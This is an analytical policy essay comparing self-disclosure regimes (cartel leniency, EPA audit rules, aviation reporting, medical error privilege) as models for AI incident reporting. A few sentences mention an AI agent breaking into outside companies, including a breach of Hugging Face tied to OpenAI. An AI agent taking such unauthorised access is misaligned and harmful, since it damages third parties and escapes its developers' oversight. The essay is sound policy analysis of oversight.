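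Leniency applications have since recovered, although customers can still sue. The OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016. Earlier OECD figures show 201 in 2021 and 248 in 2022. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Leniency is in decline… isn't it?* reports that the Commission received 32 applications in 2015, four in 2020 and 12 in 2022. A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024* reports that the number rose again in 2024. But OECD data that exclude the United States show fewer applications in 2022–2024 than in 2015–2017.

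### When there is no accomplice

Copying cartel leniency would do little to bring out capability findings, because a finding usually involves no offence to forgive and the developer has no partner that would gain by confessing first. Only the column of the payoff table where the partner stays silent applies to the developer, and in that column staying silent is the better choice. Leniency could do more to bring out incidents that break a rule, especially if other people know about them.

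The people who could inform on a developer may include outside evaluators, employees and the companies that an AI agent broke into. Hugging Face could have spoken publicly about its breach regardless of what OpenAI did. But the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July 2026 had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have informed on anyone. Evaluators are more likely to know, but a developer chooses its evaluators and can drop one that might report it. Cartel members don't have that option, because they need one another to keep prices up.

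Employees can also report a cartel, and US antitrust whistleblowers can now receive up to 30% of a fine above $1 million, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. The first award, of $1 million, came in January 2026. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* suggests that firms may confess because they fear their staff will report first. Connolly's *A Practical Look at Why A Criminal Antitrust Whistleblower Statute is Needed* (2023) reports that the US leniency policy for individuals, which offers immunity but no payment, had been used only three times since 2010.

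An AI engineer who knows about an alarming test result has normally committed no crime, so would gain nothing from immunity. Protection from being fired matters more. California's SB 53 gives this protection to employees responsible for managing the most serious risks, but it does not pay them for reporting.

The conflict over damages applies to AI more directly, because a regulator's leniency wouldn't stop the victim of an incident from suing. Lawmakers could protect the developer's report but leave its logs available to the victim, just as the EU directive protects leniency statements but leaves old emails available. Exempting the developer from damages would be harder to justify. Victims of a cartel can recover the immune firm's share from the other members, but a company harmed by a breach for which the developer is solely responsible would have nobody else to sue.

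## Environmental audits: reduced penalties and audit privilege

A factory that checks its own compliance with pollution law is in much the same position as an AI developer testing its own model. Neither has an accomplice who might confess first, and either may find a problem that nobody else would have noticed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes the scale of the work. To comply with the law at its Texas plants, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks and analyse at least four million readings. No regulator could do that at every plant in the country, so regulators depend on companies to find their own problems.

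In the early 1990s, several companies discovered that practices they had thought harmless were producing illegal emissions, and reported them to the authorities. The best-known case involved the brewer Coors in Colorado. Regulators imposed significant fines for violations they might never have found themselves. Companies called for protection, and governments created three kinds that are easy to confuse.

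### Three kinds of protection

Suppose an audit shows that a factory has been discharging wastewater without a permit, but without causing serious harm. The normal penalty is $800,000, of which $500,000 is for the gravity of the violation and $300,000 is to recover what the factory saved by not treating the water.

- Under the Audit Policy of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the factory reports the discharge and fixes it. The agency waives the $500,000 but may still collect the $300,000.
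- Under a broad state immunity law, the factory also reports and fixes the discharge, and the state cannot fine it at all. The EPA can still bring its own case under federal law.
- Under a state privilege law, the factory can keep its audit report out of court without telling anyone about the discharge. The state can still seek the full $800,000 if it can prove the violation in some other way, such as by sampling the river.

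Oregon passed the first privilege law in 1993. By August 2001, 20 states had both privilege and immunity laws, five had only privilege laws, and one, Rhode Island, had only an immunity law, according to an EPA list that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce.

### What the EPA waives and what it keeps

The EPA issued the Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. Its nine conditions, as the EPA set them out in mid-2026, are:

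1. The company found the violation through an audit or a compliance-management system.
2. It did not find the violation through monitoring that the law already required.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
4. It came forward before a regulator would probably have found the violation, whether through its own investigation or a tip.
5. It corrected the violation, usually within 60 days.
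6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same facility had not had the same or a closely related violation in the past three years, and the violation was not part of a five-year pattern across the company's facilities.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, presented no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an existing order or agreement.
9. The company cooperated.

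A company that meets all nine conditions pays no gravity-based penalty. If it meets all but the first, the EPA cuts that penalty by 75%, so a company that finds a violation by chance still has good reason to report it.

The 21 days begin when any employee or agent of the facility has reasonable grounds to think that a violation may have occurred, so the time before anyone noticed the problem doesn't count against the company. Anthropic would have met such a deadline for the visa applications. A deadline that starts this way doesn't discourage companies from examining old records.

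Other conditions would suit AI less well. Copying the second condition would deny leniency for any violation that a developer found through the safety tests EU law requires. Copying the eighth would deny leniency for the most damaging incidents.

Under the policy, the EPA can still recover the economic benefit of a violation. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In*, gives the example of a facility that neglects to sample its waste for several months. If the EPA waived all penalties, the facility could skip the sampling on purpose, disclose the violation and keep the savings. Because it has to give up the savings, it gains nothing by doing this.

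If a company discloses a crime and meets the EPA's conditions, the agency will not recommend prosecuting it. The company must act in good faith and adopt a systematic approach to preventing further violations, but it doesn't need to have found the crime through an audit. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so this protection is less secure than cartel leniency, in which the department that prosecutes also grants the immunity.

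The EPA has also said since 1986 that it will not routinely ask for audit reports to start investigations. This protection is limited because a company that wants a reduced penalty has to provide the documents the agency requests.

Critics point out that the policy is only a guideline for officials, so a company could not enforce it in court. However, NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble*, a guide for metal-finishing companies, reported that the EPA had applied the policy consistently and that some companies had benefited.

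### Companies mostly report paperwork

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented this as a success. To check what the companies had disclosed, Pfaff and Sanchirico obtained the files of 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 and compared the roughly 3,400 violations in them with about 20,000 that the EPA had pursued through normal enforcement.

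| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Normal enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency proceedings; $527,236 in court |

The Audit Policy fines are the amounts proposed before any reduction, so the discount does not explain why they are lower. In one of the largest cases, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities, including 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

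Three cases accounted for 1,493 of the violations, so a few huge cases like this could distort the percentages. Reporting failures still made up over 70% when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each file. The low fines suggest that most of these failures did not matter much, though paperwork failures can matter, because firefighters need to know what is stored in a burning building.

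More recent figures show a similar pattern. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports about 545 disclosures a year through the EPA's online system. Over half fell under emergency-planning law, which mostly concerns telling authorities about hazardous materials.

#### Why the discount attracts small violations

The structure of the penalty offers one explanation. Let F be the total fine, x the share of it that reflects gravity, and p the chance that the EPA finds the violation if the company stays silent. Silence costs pF on average. Disclosure costs F(1 − x), because the company still pays the economic benefit. The company therefore discloses when

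x > 1 − p

Whether disclosure saves a company money depends on the chance of detection and on gravity's share of the fine, not on the fine's total size. With a one-in-five chance of detection, gravity must make up more than 80% of the fine. GTE had saved just $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, while the gravity penalty that the EPA waived was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, so a chance of detection a little above 2% would have made disclosure worthwhile. For a company that saved money by not installing pollution controls, economic benefit might be half the fine, and the company would need to think detection more likely than not for disclosure to be worthwhile.

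This problem would be severe for an AI regulator. A developer that skips a promised test may be able to launch a model weeks earlier, and those weeks could be worth far more than California's maximum penalty of $1 million. Few developers would confess if the regulator took that gain, but if it let them keep it, they could deliberately skip tests for profit and confess afterwards.

Private lawsuits may have a similar effect to the penalty formula. Many environmental statutes let citizens sue violators. Pfaff and Sanchirico explain that a company that discloses and corrects a reporting failure generally cannot be sued over it, whereas one that discloses an illegal discharge into a river may face claims for the harm. Detecting a paperwork failure may also cost less than detecting a leak.

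A less innocent explanation is that companies disclose trivial violations to distract regulators from serious ones. The available data could not show which explanation was right, or how many companies found a serious leak, repaired it and told nobody. An undisclosed repair is nearly as good for the river as a disclosed one, but the same is often not true of an AI capability, because the people who need to prepare for it may be outside the company.

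### Inspections bring disclosures

The EPA has sometimes combined the offer of leniency with an explicit threat. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes a letter urging small steel mills to audit themselves and report violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections".

Most of the research suggests that this approach works. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. Stafford also found that facilities that handle hazardous waste were more likely to disclose if they were inspected frequently. Toffel and Short report that a 2005 study by Paul Stretesky and Jackson Gabriel found that companies in heavily inspected industries and regions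 were more likely to disclose violations of the Clean Air Act.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reached the opposite conclusion. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that regulators had caught, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. The choice of comparison group may partly explain this, because companies that have been caught already had regulators' attention and so are a poor guide to how companies behave without it. However, Stretesky and Gabriel also compared disclosers with companies that regulators had caught and did find an effect, so the disagreement remains.

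All of these comparisons may also overstate the effect of inspections on disclosure, because regulators send inspectors where they expect violations, and plants with more violations have more to disclose. A regulator could test for this by choosing plants at random for extra inspections.

### What happens to companies that disclose

Companies have to guess whether disclosing a violation will make the EPA trust them or suspect them. The agency has been careful not to promise fewer inspections, but one official told Toffel and Short that it had to avoid appearing to be "picking on companies who participate".

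On average, regulators seem to reward companies that disclose violations. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted their attention away from these companies, which went on to comply better and pollute less. In a pre-publication draft, they started with 688 disclosing facilities and matched them with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. They found that after disclosure, Clean Air Act inspections fell by 17% relative to the matched facilities, and accidental releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20%.

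Almost all of the improvement came from facilities with clean records. Their accidental releases fell by 23% and they were inspected less often, while disclosers with recent violations showed no clear change in either. Stafford also found that disclosers face fewer inspections afterwards, but that the benefit was larger for facilities with poor records. Her data cover hazardous waste, and the findings may differ because air pollution regulators treat disclosures differently.

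Disclosure may not have caused the improvement. Hiring a good compliance manager, for example, might lead a plant both to report violations and to have fewer spills. Regulators can still use the result, by treating voluntary disclosure from a plant with a clean record as a sign that they can safely inspect other plants instead.

The evidence that auditing alone improves compliance is weaker. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford (2011) studied manufacturers in Michigan, which has both privilege and immunity laws, and found no significant long-term effect of audits on compliance with hazardous-waste rules. Madhu Khanna and Diah Widyawati did find better compliance when they studied air pollution from facilities owned by large listed companies. However, they measured compliance around the time of the audits, so the benefit may fade. It may also depend on having a large parent company that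 can pay for repairs.

### The fight over privilege

The states' best argument for privilege is that the EPA can forgive only its own penalties. A factory's neighbours, environmental groups and other prosecutors can still use an audit against it, and a candid report by the company's engineers gives them most of the evidence they need. If that prospect stops the company from auditing, there is no report for anyone to use, and problems such as leaks go unfixed. Privilege also leaves the penalty for polluting in place, and regulators can still take samples, inspect the plant and read any records that the law requires.

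The EPA condemned broad state privilege and immunity laws as "secrecy and amnesty". An audit report is often the best evidence of what managers knew and when. Without it, a company that ignored a leak it had found can look like one that never knew about the leak. People living downstream may also need the report to learn what has been in their drinking water. Privilege also protects companies that don't fix the problems they find, unless the law makes repair a condition. The law professor David Dana argued in 1996 that a company has less reason to prevent violations if it expects immunity for any it reports.

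The EPA had considerable power in this dispute because states administer much of federal environmental law with its approval. It threatened to withdraw that approval from states whose audit laws it considered too broad, and Texas, among others, narrowed its law in response. Eric Orts and Paula Murray proposed a compromise in 1997, under which companies would get reduced fines and a privilege limited to audits carried out within a disclosure system that the EPA supervised.

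Guerrero and Innes provide the most useful evidence on this dispute, and it supports the states on privilege and the EPA on sweeping immunity. They tracked toxic pollution and government inspections in each state's industries from 1989 to 2003, as states adopted different laws. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both pollution and enforcement activity, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to more auditing, while sweeping immunity increased both.

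A less encouraging 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that state audit laws made no noticeable difference to how much manufacturers audited. If that is right, it is hard to see how privilege could have reduced pollution. But many of the laws were only two or three years old, so companies may not yet have responded. Companies may also have done the same number of audits but acted on them more readily once they could safely write down the results. States that chose privilege may also have differed from the others in ways that affected pollution.

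A more basic limitation for AI is that privilege protects a developer that tests its model and tells nobody. This protection might be worthwhile if developers would otherwise not test, but it does nothing to encourage them to publish dangerous capability findings.

### Enforcement in the background and penalties for disclosure

In the earlier model of disclosure, two forms of enforcement should have opposite effects. More inspections should encourage a company to disclose by making silence riskier, while penalties for what it discloses should discourage it.

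The environmental evidence is fairly good on inspections and much thinner on penalties for disclosure. The federal discount took effect everywhere at once, so data on its use cannot show how many companies would have come forward without it. State laws vary more. Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations when they had immunity from prosecution for them, which suggests that penalties matter even when companies also face inspections. The shortage of emissions disclosures is consistent with this, since companies still face the largest penalties for disclosing emissions violations. But nobody has compared similar companies that faced the same level of inspection but different penalties after disclosure. The Coors case shows that companies objected to harsh penalties after disclosure, but not how many others kept quiet because of them.

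A recent change at the EPA may show how softer enforcement affects voluntary disclosure. *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* (D'Angelo and Green, 2025) describes a shift towards compliance assistance and voluntary disclosure. According to *Aligning With EPA's 'Compliance First' Enforcement Policy* (Geis and Patel, 2026), the agency issued a "compliance first" memorandum on 5 December 2025 that reduces its reliance on formal enforcement. The nine conditions of the Audit Policy remain in place. Disclosures could rise or fall, because softer enforcement makes disclosing less risky but also gives companies less reason to disclose if they conclude that the EPA is less likely to catch them.

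AI developers face no inspection programme comparable to the EPA's. In 2005 the EPA inspected or evaluated about 21,000 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities it regulated, and about 1,500 facilities disclosed violations. An average facility had perhaps a 2% chance of a visit, but the chance was much higher for those with bad records, and all of them knew they could be inspected. California relies on developers' own documents, and the EU's AI Office does not make routine visits. The NSA's reported scrutiny of unreleased models may come closest, but it is secret and has no published rules for treating developers that volunteer a problem.

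An effective inspection programme for AI could be small. The EPA cannot visit a million facilities, but an AI regulator could inspect every frontier developer several times a year. Its inspectors would need access to test logs and internal results because a dangerous capability, unlike pollution, leaves no physical evidence to sample. Without such inspections, a regulator that copied the EPA's reduced penalties would probably receive reports of late filings and missing summaries, while a developer with an alarming internal result would have little reason to disclose it.

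## Aviation: confidential reports and limited immunity

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. An inspector visiting an airline could hardly have found this danger, because it came from misunderstandings between pilots and controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed people to report their own mistakes, but it was also the agency that punished people for those mistakes.

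Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA cannot discipline pilots, and it normally removes the reporter's name before anyone at the FAA sees the report.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs above the altitude that a controller assigned to her. No other aircraft is nearby. She fills in a form and sends it to NASA. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, described the steps that followed at the time:

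1. NASA checked the report for crimes and accidents. It sent crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with the reporter's name attached and a copy to the FAA. It did not check for breaches of the FAA's rules.
2. An analyst looked for urgent hazards and telephoned the reporter if the account was unclear, which happened with about 16% of reports.
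3. NASA detached the strip bearing the reporter's name, returned it to her and deleted any other identifying details, aiming to finish within 72 hours.
4. The rest went into a database, and NASA destroyed the original after 45 days.

The pilot gets two kinds of protection. The first is a use restriction, since the FAA's rules bar it from using her report in a disciplinary case unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The second matters if the FAA learns about the climb in another way, such as from radar. It can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets the four conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*:

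- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the past five years;
- she can prove that she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The identification strip that NASA returns to a pilot is her proof that she filed a report. If she broke the rule on purpose, she loses the waiver of penalties, though the FAA still can't use the report against her. NASA tells people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes, because it will pass them on with names attached.

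In the earlier model of disclosure, a developer that discloses a finding gives up its chance of escaping detection. An ASRS reporter keeps that chance, because the FAA doesn't learn who she is, and she also avoids the penalty if the FAA catches her anyway. If she has a 5% chance of being caught and a suspension would cost her $20,000 in pay, reporting saves her $1,000 on average and takes only the time needed to fill in the form.

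Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, and over 99% of them included the reporter's identity. According to the Transportation Research Board, immunity was a strong motive for reporting but not the only one, since people also report hazards that involve no violation.

Some reports got problems fixed quickly. One pilot flying towards Las Vegas on a moonless night was told he could descend to 3,500 feet. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before a controller told him it was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of this kind, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure.

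### Programmes that involve the airline

An AI developer deciding whether to report is more like an airline than a pilot. Two other US programmes involve airlines.

| | ASRS | Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any individual | An airline's employees | The company |
| Who receives the report | NASA | A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union | The FAA |
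| Protection | No FAA fine or suspension | No FAA fine or suspension, and normally no discipline by the airline | No FAA fine |
| Main exclusions | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations | Crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate disregard for safety, false reports | Deliberate violations, or those the FAA already knows about |

The ASAP committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what to do about it, such as retraining the pilot. Its members know who filed the report, so the employee depends on her employer's promise not to discipline or dismiss her.

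An ASAP report can lead to a VDRP disclosure. If a mechanic reports that he skipped an inspection, for example, the airline may discover that it has broken a rule too, and it can then disclose its own violation. The airline must stop the violation immediately and agree a lasting fix with the FAA. VDRP resembles the EPA's Audit Policy but is more generous, because the FAA waives the whole fine instead of part of it.

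### Changes in the United States

From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a study of near misses between aircraft that initially offered immunity. The FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the study ended because too few were coming in to be useful. This sequence suggests that withdrawing immunity discouraged reporting, but the account contains no counts and no comparison group. Eisenbraun takes it from testimony by an industry representative who wanted to keep immunity in ASRS. Pilots and others who had contributed to the FAA's near-miss research also believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data, which may also have discouraged them from reporting.

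In 1975 the FAA tried again with its own programme. It waived discipline, but aviation organisations distrusted the agency and most opposed the programme. When NASA took over as recipient the following year, the number of reports rose about tenfold. Eisenbraun treats this increase as support for immunity, but the FAA had already been offering immunity, so the change of recipient is the better explanation. The organisations also began recommending the programme to their members, perhaps because NASA was now receiving the reports, so the effects of NASA's role and their endorsement cannot be separated.

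The waiver originally protected everyone involved in an event if any of them reported it. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver and keeping only the anonymity. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

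Congressman John Burton, who led the committee overseeing the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the agency had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. NASA examined about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175 of them. Immunity therefore blocked some enforcement, but probably less than Bond suggested.

The compromise that followed protected only the person who filed a report, and the FAA could record a violation even when it waived the penalty. ASRS was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year before the change, and the annual total later rose to about 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. More air traffic and greater awareness of the system may account for much of that growth, and there is no comparison group, so the increase does not show that the loss of immunity had no effect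 on reporting.

Reports may also have become less informative without the total falling. After 1979, a pilot and a controller involved in the same event each had to file a report to be protected, which could increase the number of reports. But a pilot who described a colleague's mistake no longer protected that colleague, so each report might contain less. Eisenbraun expected both changes. Counting system cards would have the same weakness as a measure of openness in AI, since developers could publish just as many and put less in them.

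Around 2008, pilots' ASAP programmes lapsed at American Airlines, Comair and some other carriers. Unions said that managers had used reports to discipline pilots, and the two sides couldn't agree on new terms. The lapses show that unions preferred having no programme to having one they thought unsafe for their members, but not how many pilots would have kept reporting under weaker protection. Comparing report totals with those at airlines whose programmes continued wouldn't measure pilots' willingness to report, because a closed programme receives no reports. A better test would be whether pilots at the affected airlines sent more reports to NASA instead.

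### Denmark: secrecy, immunity and compulsion

Publicity, as well as punishment, may discourage people from reporting incidents. In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by an official at the regulator (Christensen, 2007). The penalties had not changed, but people may have feared embarrassment, or feared that a newspaper story would lead to prosecution. The fall was large and came soon after the disclosure, but Christensen does not compare it with reporting in another country, or with Danish reports that stayed confidential.

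Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that people who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. An official who reveals a reporter's identity can be punished. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only by reporting it too, so each has a reason to report. Unlike members of a cartel, they don't have to report first, because both can be protected.

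Reports rose quickly under Denmark's new reporting system. In *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark told ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, that reports of flight incidents had increased by more than 75%. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the international aviation safety network GAIN, gives a larger increase for Danish air traffic controllers, who filed 980 reports in the system's first year, up from 15 the year before.

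That increase exaggerates the effect of immunity, because the new system covered many kinds of event that controllers had not previously reported. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, which are comparable before and after the change, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. This rise cannot be credited to immunity alone either, because the same law made reporting compulsory, with fines for staying silent, and the air traffic organisation briefed its controllers extensively. In the terms of the earlier model, Denmark cut the sanction for disclosure and raised the penalty for concealment at the same time.

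Dekker and Laursen go further, writing that every reporting system received far more reports after it became confidential. Their examples include an account by the head of incident investigation at Denmark's air traffic organisation, so their evidence partly overlaps with the evidence above.

### The Netherlands: a prosecution

The Dutch case is the closest aviation has to a test of how one prosecution affects other people's reports. On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet was accelerating for take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw another airliner being towed across the runway and stopped in time. An internal investigation produced 23 recommendations, all about the system, including ambiguous buttons on a new control panel.

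A prosecutor nevertheless charged a trainee controller, an assistant controller and the supervisor with providing air traffic control dangerously. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* reports that in 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and fined the other two about $450 each. An appeal court found all three guilty in 2002 but imposed no penalty. The judges accepted that the case had deeply affected the controllers' lives.

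SKYbrary says that controllers' incident reports fell by 50% during the proceedings. The *Safety Evolution Guide* from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic organisations, gives yearly counts that show a slightly smaller fall. Controllers at LVNL, the Dutch air traffic organisation, reported 45 incidents caused by air traffic control in 2000, 36 in 2001, 26 in 2002, 27 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. The drop from 2000 to 2002 was 42%. Chance could explain part of it because the numbers are small, and reports would also fall if controllers made fewer mistakes.

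LVNL (2024) attributes the fall in reports to the 2002 convictions, but reports were already declining during the case. Reporting also recovered in 2004, two years before Dutch law began protecting reporters. If the prosecution caused the fall, its effect faded without a change in the law, perhaps because no similar case followed or because LVNL was visibly campaigning for its staff.

Two rough comparisons point in different directions. FlightGlobal reported in 2004 that Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic agency, had seen no such fall across the continent, so a Europe-wide trend doesn't explain the Dutch figures. But Houtman (2009), in *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, consulted two Dutch airlines that had been through judicial investigations after accidents, one of which led to a prosecution. Neither airline had noticed a fall in reports, though a campaign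 to encourage reporting may have hidden an effect at one of them.

Houtman, a former aviation police officer who had moved to the Dutch air traffic control organisation LVNL, suggested that controllers meet many colleagues during a shift while a pilot spends it with one, so news of a prosecution might affect controllers more. AI developers' lawyers are probably more like the controllers, because they all follow the same few cases.

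His interviews with pilots, controllers and others also suggest that fear of punishment only partly explains why people don't report incidents. They rarely gave fear of prosecution as their first reason, and they also mentioned shame and the inconvenience of the process. They tended to report incidents that recording equipment would reveal anyway, so better detection may bring in reports even where legal protection is incomplete, as the research on environmental inspections mostly found.

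LVNL acknowledges that few similar cases have been reported. The case is moderate evidence that a prosecution can temporarily reduce reporting in a close-knit profession, and weak evidence about how companies respond to a regulator.

### Southwest and repeat violations

Protecting companies that disclose violations can also leave a known danger in place. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) that 46 of its Boeing 737s had missed required checks for cracks. The aircraft had made nearly 60,000 flights without those checks. Southwest should have grounded them until they were inspected, but it kept flying them for about another week, with the knowledge of the FAA supervisor overseeing its maintenance. Inspections found cracks in several of them.

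The case became public in 2008 after two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress. The FAA then proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the following year. Stopping the violation was a condition of leniency, so the penalty was more for failing to meet that condition than for disclosing the violation.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA office overseeing Southwest had become too close to the airline and had repeatedly accepted disclosures of missed safety orders without making sure that the airline fixed the underlying cause. If the regulator doesn't require a fix, a company can save money by complying late, disclose the violation, and do the same again. In 2009 the inspector general also warned that weak FAA guidance left ASAP open to abuse, and a 2014 review found that the FAA did not use VDRP disclosures enough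 to identify wider risks.

These findings show that officials must check repairs and keep track of repeat offenders. A rule like the EPA's against repeat violations would have forced the office to look at Southwest's history. An AI regulator might be especially prone to the same closeness, because its staff would deal with the same few developers year after year. The findings don't show that leniency made flying more dangerous overall, since nobody knows how many of the violations would have stayed hidden without it.

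### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

ASRS can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of others. To win the support of aviation organisations, its founders also agreed to remove airline names and aircraft models from the database. But a report of the Hugging Face breach would identify OpenAI even if every name were deleted. A developer that reports as a company therefore has to rely on legal limits on what the recipient and the enforcer may do with the report.

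Individual engineers could stay anonymous more easily, and some proposals for an AI version of ASRS would let them report directly. But if only a few dozen people know about a test result, a detailed report greatly narrows down who could have written it.

Aviation reports are also numerous and similar. Two pilots' accounts were enough to expose the fault at Las Vegas because they described the same airspace and procedure. AI developers have disclosed far fewer incidents, involving different models, tools and tests, so patterns would be harder to identify. Near misses in internal logs might be common enough to be useful, but developers would have to agree on what to record.

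Confidentiality is easier to defend in aviation because the NTSB separately investigates accidents and publishes its findings. It can compel evidence but doesn't impose penalties, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. AI has no equivalent body, so a confidential channel could hide the incidents that the public most needs to know about.

Dangerous capability findings have no close parallel in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects accounts of hazards and events in aviation. Aviation authorities learn what a new airliner can do by requiring the manufacturer to test it and show them the results before it carries passengers, so they don't depend on the manufacturer to volunteer alarming results.

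Separating the body that collects reports from the one that enforces the rules transfers better to AI. A report to the Dutch parliament, reproduced by the official publications service, Officiële Bekendmakingen, recommended a separate body like the one in the United States instead of leaving reports with the aviation inspectorate. One reason was that the work needed specialists in human error. An AI equivalent would need experts in model behaviour and a rule against passing reports to agencies such as the FTC. Hospitals have similarly borrowed from aviation, though they rely more on legal privilege.

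ASRS still offers little evidence about publication, since its reporters confide in NASA and the public sees only anonymous summaries. The Danish experience of 1997 suggests that people report less to a regulator if they expect it to publish what they wrote. LVNL later showed that an organisation can publish its own incidents without obvious damage to reporting. Since 2014 it has posted a basic notice of each serious incident on its website within five working days and added the findings later, although it publishes nothing about accidents. CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide* to the practice says controllers accept it and that incidents LVNL announces itself attract little or no media attention.

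According to LVNL's *Safety Communication*, prosecutors use the register to check that LVNL has followed up on incidents, which makes them more willing to take no action on harmless ones. But LVNL began publishing only after the law had protected its controllers for eight years, and it has no competitors that could exploit what it reveals.

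## Medicine: legal privilege for error reports

NASA protects pilots by removing their names, while American hospitals rely on a legal privilege that keeps a report out of court even when everyone knows who wrote it. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can obtain this privilege by sending its account of a mistake to a patient safety organization, which collects such accounts from multiple providers and helps them avoid repeating the mistakes.

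### What a patient's lawyer can get

Suppose a nurse takes the wrong vial from a drug cabinet and injures a patient. The hospital interviews its staff and concludes that the two vials looked alike, that nurses had stopped reading the cabinet's constant warnings, and that the ward was understaffed. It writes up these findings in a root-cause analysis for its patient safety organization.

Under the U.S. Code, neither the patient's lawyer nor a licensing board can obtain that analysis or use it as evidence. The privilege covers reports, data and written or oral statements that the hospital assembles for the organization and sends to it. It also covers the organization's own work and the deliberations inside the hospital's system for preparing reports.

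The privilege doesn't cover the medical record, billing information or other original records. It also doesn't cover anything the hospital collects or keeps separately, even if the hospital sends the organization a copy. The lawyer can still read the patient's chart, question the nurse under oath and hire an expert to work out what went wrong.

In a criminal case, a judge can release privileged material only after reading it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The hospital may not dismiss or refuse to promote an employee for reporting in good faith, though the act doesn't protect the mistake itself. Sharing a document in the ways the act permits doesn't end the privilege, an assurance Capital One didn't have when it circulated its breach report among technical staff.

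### When a state requires the record

Many states require hospitals to record or report serious errors. The government's final rule, in the Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), requires hospitals to meet these state duties with material that is not privileged, so a hospital cannot satisfy both state and federal law with one privileged document. When the federal health department issued new guidance, HHS's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), HealthExec reported that the department thought some providers were nonetheless keeping required records in their patient-safety systems and then calling them confidential.

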